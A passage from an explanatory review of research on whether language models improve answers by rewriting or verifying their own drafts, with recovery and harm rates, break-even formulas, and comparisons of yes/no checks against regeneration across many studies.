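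The software around the model can also determine the result. OLMo 3 7B had 533 correct GSM8K answers both before and after the second call, but in 432 cases its reply contained no explicit decision, so the software kept the old answer by default. Devstral 2 123B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 91.4% to 30.5%, below the roughly 50% that random guessing would score on yes/no questions. This suggests that the model reversed most of its answers or wrote many that the software couldn't read, which Zhang counts as wrong.

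Zhang also built *gates*, small classifiers that use the draft's format, its length and the model's confidence to determine whether the model should rewrite it. With a gate, Qwen2.5 7B scored 86.0% on BoolQ, compared with 80.8% for its drafts and 72.3% when it rewrote every draft. On GSM8K, the gate for Llama 3.1 8B added only 0.6 points to the gain from rewriting every draft. On Corr2Cause, rewriting every draft raised Qwen3-Coder 30B from 56.1% to 83.7%, but its gate left the score at 56.1%. Zhang then chose among the drafts, the rewrites and the gate for each model and task. In 10 of 82 cases, the chosen option still scored below the drafts.

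Zhang calls the gating results exploratory because the surviving records don't always show that the test questions were separate from the training questions. The audit leaves out commercial models, and its prompts and length limits vary between models. For Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K, the main record shows a rise from 35.5% to 36.1%, while a separate diagnostic record shows a fall to about 8.3%. Zhang could not establish how the two runs are related. The audit is good evidence that harm is common, but its figures for individual models may not hold in other setups.

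### "Are you sure?"

The question "Are you sure?" gives the model no new evidence, but the model may treat it as a sign that its answer is wrong. *Answer-flipping* is a change of answer under this kind of pressure. It can repair errors, but if the model is as likely to change a correct answer as a wrong one, it does so only by luck.

Suppose a model changes a share *s* of its answers, regardless of whether they are correct, and picks at random among the other options. On a question with *k* options:

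harm rate = s

recovery rate = s / (k − 1)

break-even accuracy = recovery / (recovery + harm) = 1 / k

A model that flips answers regardless of whether they are correct breaks even if its drafts score the same as guessing, and improves only if they score lower. This holds however often it flips. On yes/no questions, guessing scores 50%. A model with 80% of its drafts correct that flips 30% of its answers this way would repair 6% of all answers and spoil 24%, lowering its score to 62%.

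Real models do better than this, but some prompts bring them close to it. In their 2024 experiments, Yang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B reconsider its answers under three prompts. One simply asked the question again, one encouraged confidence in the first answer, and one asked the model to look for errors. The table restates their results as recovery and harm rates and adds the break-even points:

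| Prompt and task | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again, GSM8K | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84% |
| Encourage confidence, GSM8K | 32.9% | 6.5% | 84% |
| Look for errors, GSM8K | 47.9% | 22.3% | 68% |
| Ask again, BoolQ | 29.8% | 14.0% | 68% |
| Encourage confidence, BoolQ | 8.9% | 3.9% | 70% |
| Look for errors, BoolQ | 62.3% | 45.4% | 58% |

On GSM8K, when asked to look for errors, the model repaired only slightly more wrong answers than when simply asked again, but it spoiled well over twice as many correct ones. On BoolQ, asking it to look for errors brought the break-even point to 58%, not far above the 50% for flipping answers blindly. Solved examples in the prompt had a similar effect. Examples of a model keeping a correct answer led it to spoil fewer correct answers but also to repair fewer wrong ones.

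Zhang compared five revision prompts on BoolQ questions. Every prompt lowered average accuracy, even the two that encouraged the model to keep its answer. A neutral prompt, which told the model to double-check but not to change its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it, lowered accuracy the least. The experiment has no error margins for the individual prompts, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

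Training may also change this balance. Yang and colleagues trained models on examples that pair a question and a first answer, either correct or wrong, with the right final answer. This improved recovery and lowered harm at the same time, which their prompts had not done.

### Tasks where a model can test its answer

A model has a better reason to change its answer when it can test that answer against explicit conditions. Stav and colleagues studied this with Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem gives a list of clauses such as "x1 is true or x4 is false", and the solver must make each variable true or false so that every clause holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking a proposed one only requires going through the clauses one by one.

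The study used 234 SAT problems, all of which had solutions. The second prompt told the model to check every clause and either confirm its solution or correct it. On average, this removed 66% of the original errors. The table compares SAT with the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It converts their shares of all questions into recovery and harm rates:

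| Model | SAT accuracy | SAT recovery | SAT harm | BBEH recovery | BBEH harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 68% | under 1% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 58% | under 1% | 27% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 25% | 3% |

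On SAT, no model spoiled more than 2.1% of all its answers. The highest figure elsewhere was 13.25%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the BBEH questions. Haiku had answered only 35.0% of those correctly, so it spoiled 38% of its correct answers. It repaired almost as many answers as it spoiled, so its accuracy fell only to 34.5%.

To see whether ease of checking explains the difference, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 23 BBEH tasks for how easily a solver could verify an answer. Tasks with higher ratings tended to gain more from rewriting, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean the two orders match exactly). The amount of reasoning a task requires also correlated with the gain, at 0.54. Rewriting raised scores by 12.7 points on time arithmetic and lowered them by 4.3 on movie recommendations, which are hard to verify and need little reasoning. One exception was logic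 puzzles about who lives in which house, which gained the most, 16.2 points, despite a below-average rating for ease of checking.

The SAT results are the strongest evidence here for rewriting without outside help. But the second prompt explained how to check a solution clause by clause, while the first asked only for an analysis and an answer. That procedure may explain part of the gain, although Stav and colleagues say they made sure the second prompt added no new task information. They also didn't test whether using the extra calls for several new attempts would have worked as well.

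Some of the models' gains on other tasks look more like the result of switching answers than of correcting errors. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 spoiled 77% of its correct answers and repaired only 12% of its wrong ones, yet its score rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. Because so few of its original answers were correct, almost any reshuffling could raise the score.

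Frequent rewriting doesn't always make answers worse. In Codenames, a word game, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 98.7% of its clues and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85.0% and its score rose from 1.198 to 1.289. Unlike a correct invoice amount, a good clue often has equally good alternatives.

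### Does the method or the answer format matter?

Tie and colleagues compared several ways of rewriting across a range of models and seven sets of questions. RCI, whose prompts Huang and colleagues had mostly used, lowered average accuracy on four of the seven sets. *Self-Refine* raised average accuracy on all six sets where Tie and colleagues tested it, with gains of 5.3 points on GSM8K and 6.7 on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems.

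A better first prompt could match some of these gains. Asking for a chain of thought in a single call raised the GSM8K average from 86.5% to 92.0%, slightly above the 91.7% that *Self-Refine* reached. But on MATH the same request lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, so it isn't a general substitute for rewriting.

The largest reported gain is the least convincing. *Self-Refine* raised the average on GPQA from 18.6% to 40.7%, but these science questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. A capable model that scores below this has probably given many answers in a format that could not be scored, and a second call could fix the format without correcting the science.

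Tie and colleagues also measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired and spoiled answers using Chain-of-Verification. In this method, the model writes questions that test its draft, answers them, and then revises the draft. The last two columns of the table follow from the reported rates and Claude's draft accuracy:

| Task | Correct drafts | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even | Expected change in points |
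|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | 80% | +18.8 |
| AQUA (algebra) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | 82% | +0.2 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several sources) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | 89% | +0.2 |

Tie and colleagues treat these rates as a success because recovery is far higher than harm. But on AQUA and HotpotQA, Claude's drafts were already accurate enough that the repairs and the damage almost cancel out. RARR, a method that searches the web for evidence, spoiled 4.3% of the correct AQUA answers and repaired 49.3% of the wrong ones, which would give a gain of nearly 6 points.

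The format of the answer may also matter. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) had six models answer the same questions both in their own words and by choosing from a list of options. One set of questions asked what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the other tested for common misconceptions. Each model could revise its answer up to five times.

Models changed free-form answers more often than multiple-choice ones, repairing more wrong answers but also spoiling more correct ones. Most repairs came in the first one or two rounds, and later rounds spoiled more answers. With a list of options, models mostly kept their correct answers but rarely abandoned wrong ones.

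Rahmani and colleagues found that multiple-choice answers were stable, but Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy collapsed on CommonSenseQA, which is also multiple-choice. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Rahmani and colleagues asked models to review their previous responses and give a final answer, while Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer. The models and questions may also matter, since Llama 2's accuracy collapsed on CommonSenseQA even when the prompt only asked it to verify its answer. These results suggest that giving a model a list of options doesn't reliably stop it from changing correct answers to wrong ones.

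### What happens after more rounds?

If one rewrite improves accuracy, it may seem sensible to request another. With constant recovery and harm rates, however, accuracy only moves towards the break-even point, as Yang and colleagues' formula for repeated rounds predicts. To see why, let A be the share of correct answers before a round, r the recovery rate and h the harm rate. Then:

new A = A × (1 − h) + (1 − A) × r = r + (1 − r − h) × A

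Accuracy stops changing at the break-even point, r / (r + h). Calling this L and subtracting it from both sides gives:

new A − L = (1 − r − h) × (A − L)

When r and h add up to less than 1, the distance between accuracy and the break-even point shrinks by the same factor in every round, and accuracy never crosses that point.

The rates that Yang and colleagues measured on GSM8K show both directions. When they asked Llama 3 8B the question again, its recovery rate was 44.9% and its harm rate 8.3%, which gives a limit of 84.4%. GPT-4 Turbo's rates were 23.9% and 3.2%, for a limit of 88.2%. The table shows the measured accuracy for the draft and the first round, and the formula's predictions for the next two:

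| Model | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 81.5% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 91.1% | 90.3% | 88.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo loses accuracy in every round because its initial accuracy is above its limit. Yang and colleagues tested the formula directly by artificially changing the starting accuracy, and repeated rewriting led to the same final accuracy each time. They also gave models an answer key that protected correct answers, which makes h zero and the limit 100%, and accuracy did approach 100%. The early methods that used an answer key had the same advantage.

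Other studies partly support this pattern. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, also found that question-answering performance stabilized over repeated rounds. In *Self-Refine*, the average score for including a list of concepts rose from 29.0% to 40.3%, then 46.7%, then 49.7%, so each gain was about half the previous one.

In tests by Rahmani and colleagues, free-form answers sometimes improved at first and then got worse. Constant values of r and h that add up to less than 1 can't produce that pattern, because they move accuracy in only one direction. The pattern may have appeared because Rahmani and colleagues' models saw all their earlier answers, while Yang and colleagues showed their models only the latest one.

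The rates can also change between rounds because questions differ. Suppose 100 drafts are wrong, and the model has a 60% chance of repairing each of 50 and no chance of repairing the rest. The first round repairs 30, a recovery rate of 30%. Of the 70 still wrong, only 20 are repairable, so the second round repairs about 12, or 17%. If the harm rate stays the same, the break-even point falls too, and a second rewrite can lower accuracy even when the first one raised it.

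## Which check finds more errors when both are tried on the same outputs?

The catch rates and recovery rates so far come mostly from separate studies that used different models, tasks and drafts. Running both checks on the same drafts is a fairer comparison. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with 7,227 trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google.

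Gemma first gave a short answer without reasoning and rated its confidence. In a second call, it was given the question and its answer and had to reply with one letter, Y for correct or N for incorrect. In a third call, it gave its current best answer. The temperature was 0 throughout, so random sampling can't explain a changed answer.

Gemma output Y for 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Accuracy still rose from 75.5% on its first answers to 79.2% on its second. It changed nearly all the wrong answers it had rejected, but also 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted.

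The table scales the counts from the paper's appendix to 1,000 questions. The share of endorsed errors in that appendix is 69%.

| Verdict on the wrong answer | Wrong answers | Changed | Repaired (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 75 | 73 | 27 |
| Y | 169 | 45 | 16 |
| Both | 244 | 118 | 43 |

The last column is an estimate because the paper gives only a rough success rate for each group. The accuracy gain and the published significance test imply that, per 1,000 questions, the model corrected about 43 wrong answers and made about 6 right answers wrong. That means 36% of the wrong answers it changed became right, and the table applies this rate to both rows. Kumaran and colleagues report success rates of about 28% to 40% across the groups, so the true figure for endorsed errors is probably between 13 and 18.

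If a system had requested a new answer only when the yes/no check returned N, it would have missed about 16 of the 43 repairs and prevented at most 6 correct answers from being changed to wrong ones. Accuracy would have risen to about 78%, compared with 79.2% when Gemma answered every question again.

### How independent were the two checks?

The prompt for the second answer included the first answer and the verdict, in the form "You said:" followed by Y or N. An N in the prompt strongly favors a changed answer, so the very high rate of change after an N is partly due to the model staying consistent with its verdict. A Y may likewise have discouraged changes. The experiment therefore can't show how many errors Gemma would have corrected without first giving a verdict.

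The first prompt did not allow reasoning and the verdict was a single letter, but the second answers often contained reasoning and hedging. Some of the additional repairs may come from the freedom to write more, rather than from the switch from judging to answering.

The longer answers were also harder to mark. GPT-4o marked both sets, and its marks agreed with a simple text comparison for 93.2% of the first answers but only 83.8% of the second, longer ones. Text comparison is a crude test of a long answer, so the lower agreement doesn't mean GPT-4o was wrong, but the 3.7-point gain depends on its marking.

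Kumaran and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, on 3,500 questions. Accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.2%. Qwen endorsed 50.4% of its errors. It changed 85.3% of the errors it had rejected and 17.3% of those it had endorsed. The effect of a gate is easier to calculate here because the paper gives success rates for each group. Per 1,000 questions, Qwen corrected about 58 wrong answers and made 11 right answers wrong. A gate would have kept 45 of the corrections and 9 of the new errors, for a net gain of 36 right answers instead of 47.

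A third test used MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Gemma rarely changed its answer unless it had chosen "neutral". On those 3,395 items its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 66.1%, but the gate would have blocked almost no corrections, because Gemma changed only 0.2% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. The second answer had to be a single label, which left no room for reasoning. This fits the idea that longer answers helped on the trivia questions, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

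In the next table, any changed answer counts as a warning and is compared with the N verdict. The figures are calculated from the published rates, except for the last entry for Gemma's trivia answers. That entry is the estimated share spoiled, which should be close to the share changed.

| Test | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers changed | Correct answers rejected | Correct answers changed |
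|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 31% | 49% | 2% | about 1% |
| Qwen, trivia | 50% | 51% | 5% | 2% |
| Gemma, MNLI "neutral" | 66% | 48% | 45% | 18% |

On trivia, Gemma's second answers exposed far more errors than its yes/no verdicts did. Qwen's two checks found about the same number of errors, though not all the same ones. On MNLI, the yes/no question found more errors but also rejected nearly half of the correct answers. Across the three tests, the second answer's most consistent advantage was that it flagged fewer correct answers as wrong.

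### Planted errors

Gemma could be accepting so many of its own errors because it has a general habit of saying yes. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 1,929 of the trivia questions. Some were plausible, some were on the right topic but clearly wrong, and some came from an unrelated subject. The prompt attributed each answer to a "candidate" instead of to the model.

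| Wrong answer shown to Gemma | Accepted | Changed in the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 31% | 75% |
| On topic but clearly wrong | 11% | 93% |
| Unrelated | 2% | 99% |

On the same questions, Gemma accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, and it accepted them more often the more plausible they were. It still accepted at least 97% of correct answers in every condition, so it was distinguishing right answers from wrong ones and not just becoming stricter.

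This doesn't show that a model is more likely to accept an answer because it wrote it. Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly the first time, so it usually knew the right answer when it saw a planted error. It was less likely to know the answer to questions it had got wrong itself. When Gemma replaced a planted error, the new answer was correct 83% to 89% of the time, compared with about a third of the time when it replaced one of its own.

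Again, regenerating and correcting the output caught slightly more errors than asking yes or no. Gemma rejected 69% of the plausible planted errors when asked yes or no, and changed 75% when it regenerated the output. The difference shrank as the errors became more obvious.

### The verdict exists before the question

Kumaran and colleagues also recorded Gemma's *activations*, the numbers a language model computes at each token. Activations can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. The researchers recorded them at the line break between Gemma's answer and the request to verify it, so these activations could reflect the question and the answer but not the request.

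They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier applied to the activations, to predict whether Gemma would say Y or N. Its AUROC was 0.986 (guessing gives 0.5). Among wrong answers alone, it was 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of outward signals, such as the stated confidence. So Gemma's choice of Y or N was largely determined before it reached the question.

The researchers tested whether these activations affect the verdict by replacing the answer's tokens with averages, which almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back about 74% of that ability. Erasing only the line break had no effect, probably because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

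Predicting which changes would succeed was much harder. Among wrong answers that Gemma changed, its stated confidence and the strength of its verdict predicted success no better than guessing, and the probe reached only 0.614. The probe did better on MNLI, at 0.862, and on the planted errors. A company that can see only the model's text therefore couldn't use Gemma's stated confidence to decide which new trivia answers to trust.

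### Asking smaller questions about the draft

The yes/no check in these tests asks about the whole answer at once. Chain-of-Verification, the method that Tie and colleagues later tried with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, breaks the draft into smaller questions. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, introduced it with four steps. Applied to our invoice, they could go like this:

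1. The model writes a draft, which gives the amount to pay as 1,440.00.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test it, such as "How much has the customer already paid?"
3. It answers the questions. Here the answer is 200.00.
4. It writes a final version that takes the answers into account, with 1,240.00 as the amount to pay.

In the original tests, the model had no document to consult, so it answered from memory. Dhuliawala and colleagues tried several versions of the third step. In the *joint* version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in view. In the *two-step* version, it answers the questions in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. The *factored* version also leaves out the draft, and gives each question its own prompt so that one answer can't influence another.

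They used Llama 65B, a 2023 model, for two kinds of list. One set of 56 questions asked for people of a given profession born in a given city, with answers from the database Wikidata. The other had 55 questions based on Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. Precision is the share of listed items that are correct:

| Version | Precision, Wikidata | Correct names per list | Wrong names per list | Precision, Wikipedia categories |
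|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 17% | 0.59 | 2.95 | 12% |
| Joint | 29% | 0.41 | 0.98 | 15% |
| Two-step | 36% | 0.38 | 0.68 | 21% |
| Factored | 32% | 0.38 | 0.79 | 22% |

Both versions that hid the draft did better than the joint version. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to repeat errors in its prompt.

Most of the improvement on Wikidata came from deleting names. The two-step version cut the number of wrong names by 77% and the number of correct names by 36%. That is a substantial loss for a user who needs a complete list, and precision doesn't measure it.

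On two other tasks, the model lost less correct information. On 418 factual questions with several answers each, the factored version raised precision from 40% to 50% and the share of correct answers found from 38% to 46%. For short biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues added a prompt asking the model to compare each new answer with the draft. This *factor+revise* version raised the share of supported facts from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. By these averages, the model kept about 8.8 of 9.3 supported facts and removed about half of the unsupported ones.

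### Does the form of the smaller question matter?

Dhuliawala and colleagues also compared open questions, such as "Where was this politician born?", with yes/no questions, such as "Was this politician born in Boston?" The model rewrote its list after answering either kind, so the comparison isolates the effect of including the claim in the question and doesn't compare a verdict with a rewrite.

| Questions, Wikipedia categories | Precision, joint | Precision, factored |
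|---|---|---|
| Open questions written by the model | 15% | 22% |
| Yes/no questions written by the model | 15% | 19% |
| Fixed yes/no question for every item | 13% | 16% |

Open questions did three points better than yes-or-no questions when the draft was hidden, but the form of the question made no difference when the draft was in view. The three-point gap is weak evidence because it amounts to three or four items. The final lists in the factored version held about two items each, or roughly 110 in the whole test.

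The paper's ChatGPT examples show the kind of mistake that open questions might avoid. ChatGPT correctly gave 29 July 1957 when asked for the birth date of Fumio Kishida, the former Japanese prime minister, but said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July 1957. It also agreed that John F. Kennedy Jr. was born in Boston, then named a hospital in Washington in the same reply. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is.

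A larger difference appeared between asking for a list and asking about one item. About 17% of the names in the Wikidata drafts were correct, but the model correctly answered about 70% of the individual questions about those names. Recalling where a named person was born is easier than recalling who was born in a given city, so a model can correct some of its own lists without new information.

### Do newer models benefit?

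*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* tests eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on two ways of checking the same first answers to mathematics, science and common-sense questions. In one, the model read its full response and gave a verdict. In the other, it wrote up to five questions about the response, answered each in a separate call without seeing the response, and then judged the response against those answers.

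The method with separate questions caught 59% of the errors and the first method caught 55%, with the same false alarm rate. When the verdicts guided corrections, the separate questions also led to larger accuracy gains for six of the eight models. This supports the 2023 result, but four percentage points is a small improvement in detection for a check that can take seven calls instead of one. The researchers also ran the full Chain-of-Verification method for up to ten rounds, and it barely improved the accuracy of Llama 70B and Qwen 32B.

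Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tried Chain-of-Verification on more recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B). The models had to state facts such as the molecular formula of a drug or the *space group* of a crystal, which describes its symmetry. The check lowered the error rate for formulas from 21.7% to 18.8%, while the rate for space groups went from 5.8% to 6.0%. For *formation energy*, a measure of a compound's stability, the error rate went from 31.3% to 29.5%, after the researchers allowed for a formatting problem.

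A simpler prompt, which asked the model to critique and revise its answer, made its answers on formation energies worse, correcting 35 wrong ones but spoiling 55 correct ones. Polat and colleagues argue that a model can't supply a value it never learned, however it phrases the question. Many of the compounds were obscure, whereas the model could correctly answer direct questions about many of the names in the 2023 tests' lists.

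### Does the paper exist, or who wrote it?

A company can also ask the model for something it should know only if the draft is right. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, tested this on invented books and papers. They asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, or 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if a web search for its exact wording found nothing. On a sample of 100 titles, each of four experts agreed with these labels at least 99% of the time.

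In the *direct* check, Agrawal and colleagues asked the same model whether the title existed, using three wordings ten times each, and took the share of yes answers as the score. In the *indirect* check, they asked the model who wrote the work, three times in separate sessions, and then had it estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped. The idea is that a model tends to name the same authors for a real paper but make up different ones each time for a paper that doesn't exist.

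The indirect check resembles blind regeneration, but it regenerates a related fact, not the draft itself, and it can't repair a false title.

| Model | Invented titles | More accurate check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | About equal |
| ChatGPT | 59.6% | Indirect |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | Indirect |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% | Direct |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% | Direct |

For GPT-4, the AUROC was 0.878 for the indirect check and 0.887 for the plainest direct question. No check worked well on the two small Llama models, but the best single one was a direct question mentioning that a language model had produced the reference. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best result for all six models, so each kind of question caught something the other missed.

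The number of calls doesn't explain the indirect check's success with ChatGPT, GPT-3 and Llama 2 70B. That check used three answers and some comparisons between them, while the model answered each direct question ten times. Wording may matter more, as Agrawal and colleagues warn that different prompts could change the result of their comparison.

The two checks also make different errors. Direct questions tended to miss false titles that sounded plausible, such as a survey of a well-known topic. The indirect check failed when a false title suggested an obvious author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The indirect check can also reject a real paper if the model can generate its title but not its authors' names.

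### More catches, more false alarms

No one seems to have closely repeated the author test on current models, but Polat and colleagues made a related comparison. They checked the chemical claims from their first experiment in two ways. In one, a separate reasoning model judged each claim without tools. In the other, the original model generated eight fresh answers, and the claim was flagged if no answer accounted for more than a quarter of them. The study therefore compares a yes/no verdict from a different model with blind regeneration by the model that wrote the claims.

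For molecular formulas, the judge caught 71% of the errors and the fresh answers caught 85%. But 86% of the judge's rejections were right, compared with only 40% of the flags from the fresh answers. If 217 of 1,000 formulas are wrong, as in the first experiment, the results would look like this:

| Check | Errors caught | Correct formulas flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict | 154 | 25 | 3% |
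| Eight fresh answers | 184 | 277 | 35% |

Regeneration catches 30 more errors but also flags about 250 more correct formulas. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does and how much work a review takes. A different threshold for agreement would change both numbers, so the 85% isn't enough to conclude that regeneration is better at telling right formulas from wrong ones.

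A high detection rate can be misleading, as results on formation energies show. Polat and colleagues used a program to compare claims with a database, then added the disagreement test to catch errors the program missed. The share of errors detected rose from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. For Claude Sonnet 5, the disagreement test also flagged 94% of the correct values, because the model's answers varied between attempts whether or not the first was right. When the models retried the flagged items without a reference value, only 46% of the new answers were correct.

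## Why can producing the content again reveal an error that a yes/no question misses?

In the tests with trivia questions and molecular formulas, producing answers again exposed errors that a yes/no verdict had missed. There are several possible reasons, which call for different prompts. For example, if producing the answer again helps because the model writes out more of its working, a yes/no check that asks for working should give much of the same benefit.

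### A new version has to commit to an answer

A "yes" contains nothing to compare with the draft. If the model writes the invoice record again, it has to put a figure in the amount field, and a simple program can detect any figure other than 1,440.00.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) showed that a model can approve two conflicting answers while producing only one. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on invented facts such as the cure for a fictional disease. They then changed the answers in the training sentences and trained the models further. When asked for the cure, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked whether each answer was correct, they said yes to both. No training sentence had told them that the old answer was wrong.

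This matters most when a model checks records written before a fact changed. A model that no longer produces the old answer is unlikely to put it in a new draft, so this matters less when it checks its own drafts.

A second version can also make an error easier to find. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models to find the first wrong step in students' solutions to math problems. The models saw the student's work alone, with the reference solution, or with a corrected version that the same model had written.

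| Model and problems | Student's work alone | With reference solution | With corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, school level | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3 70B, harder | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o, school level | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o, harder | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |

The corrected version probably helped because it followed the student's method, so the two could be compared step by step. However, the models were given the reference solution when they wrote it, which a model checking its own draft does not have.

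Disagreement is also a poor sign of error when a question has several right answers. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of naming a noble gas. Helium and oganesson are both correct, but a model is unlikely to produce them equally often. If the draft has oganesson and the new version has helium, the comparison wrongly signals an error, while a good yes/no check would accept both. This is less of a problem for content with one right answer, such as an invoice amount.

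### Producing and judging are partly separate abilities

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15, but replied "False" when asked whether 7+8=15 was true. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* to introduce *generator-validator consistency*, which measures how often a model's verdict agrees with its own answer.

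A model that always approved its own answers would be perfectly consistent. To prevent this, the researchers had the model produce and then judge both a correct answer and a deliberately wrong one on some tasks, and choose between two options in random order on others. Guessing would give 50% consistency. GPT-4 averaged 75.8%, with 95.3% on general knowledge, 75.6% on arithmetic and 62.0% on a puzzle about changing one number in an equation.

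A low score doesn't show whether the error is in what the model produced or in its judgment of it. In one of the paper's examples, the model produces 4×7 + 3×11 = 52 and then correctly judges it false, since the left side equals 61.

Later work measures the gap in more detail. *RankAlign* (2025) takes many possible answers to a question and correlates two scores for each, one for how readily the model would produce the answer and one for how readily it would approve it. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair to rare answers, and derive a correction. Let V be the probability that the model considers an answer correct. Let G be its probability of producing that answer when asked for a correct one, and W its probability of producing it when asked for a wrong one. If the model never gives a correct answer when asked for a wrong one, or the reverse, then:

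G = V × (chance of choosing this answer, if it is correct)

W = (1 − V) × (chance of choosing this answer, if it is wrong)

A familiar word is more likely to come up in both cases. If familiarity has the same effect on both chances, they cancel when G is divided by W:

G / W = V / (1 − V)

Real models don't follow these rules exactly, but the correction still helped. When Gemma 2 9B named members of categories, the correlation between producing an answer and approving it rose from 0.32 to 0.48. When it followed detailed writing instructions, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.25, and a simpler correction for familiarity raised it to 0.44. Part of the gap therefore comes from how common an answer is, but much of the gap remains after the correction.

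In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for a cause inside four small models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models judged short solutions to problems that required adding two single-digit numbers. In some solutions the error appeared once, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." In others, both the sum and the final answer were 16.

The four models often noticed an error when the numbers in a solution didn't match. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the weakest of them, correctly judged both the faulty solution and its error-free version in about 60% of these pairs, but in only 12.4% of pairs when the same wrong number appeared twice. Yet all four models could complete every sum correctly.

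The researchers traced the verdicts to a few *attention heads*, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. These heads responded to whether the digits in the two places matched, not to whether the sum was right. They are mainly in the middle layers, but the correct sum becomes readable only in later layers, after the comparison. When the researchers fed the later result back into an early layer, Qwen's accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points.

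Writing the sum out should have a similar effect, because all the model's layers can use a number once it is in the text. This is an inference, since the models in the experiment had to give their verdict immediately. The finding also covers only small models and very simple sums.

For facts, asking yes or no can work better than regenerating. Davidson and colleagues found that their models learned to recognise invented facts before they could produce them. After further training on unrelated material, the models' ability to produce the facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and stayed higher. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar gap on basketball scores and share prices from years with moderate coverage. A model may therefore recognise that an answer is wrong without being able to produce the right one. But the wrong answers in these tests were planted, and models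 find planted errors easier to reject than their own.

Skill at producing answers doesn't guarantee skill at judging them, or vice versa. Nie and colleagues found that o3 judged answers better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini was better at producing them.

### More working on the problem

A model that answers only yes or no has little room to work through a problem. In *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, Wu and Yao (2025) tested the effect of having a model check an answer that carries no useful information. For mathematics problems, they suggested 1 as the answer, warned that it might be wrong, and asked the model to check it before solving the problem. For multiple-choice science questions, they suggested a random option.

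| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.0% → 87.2% | 59.8% → 65.6% | 30.8% → 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.9% → 95.8% | 75.6% → 78.8% | 42.4% → 44.9% |
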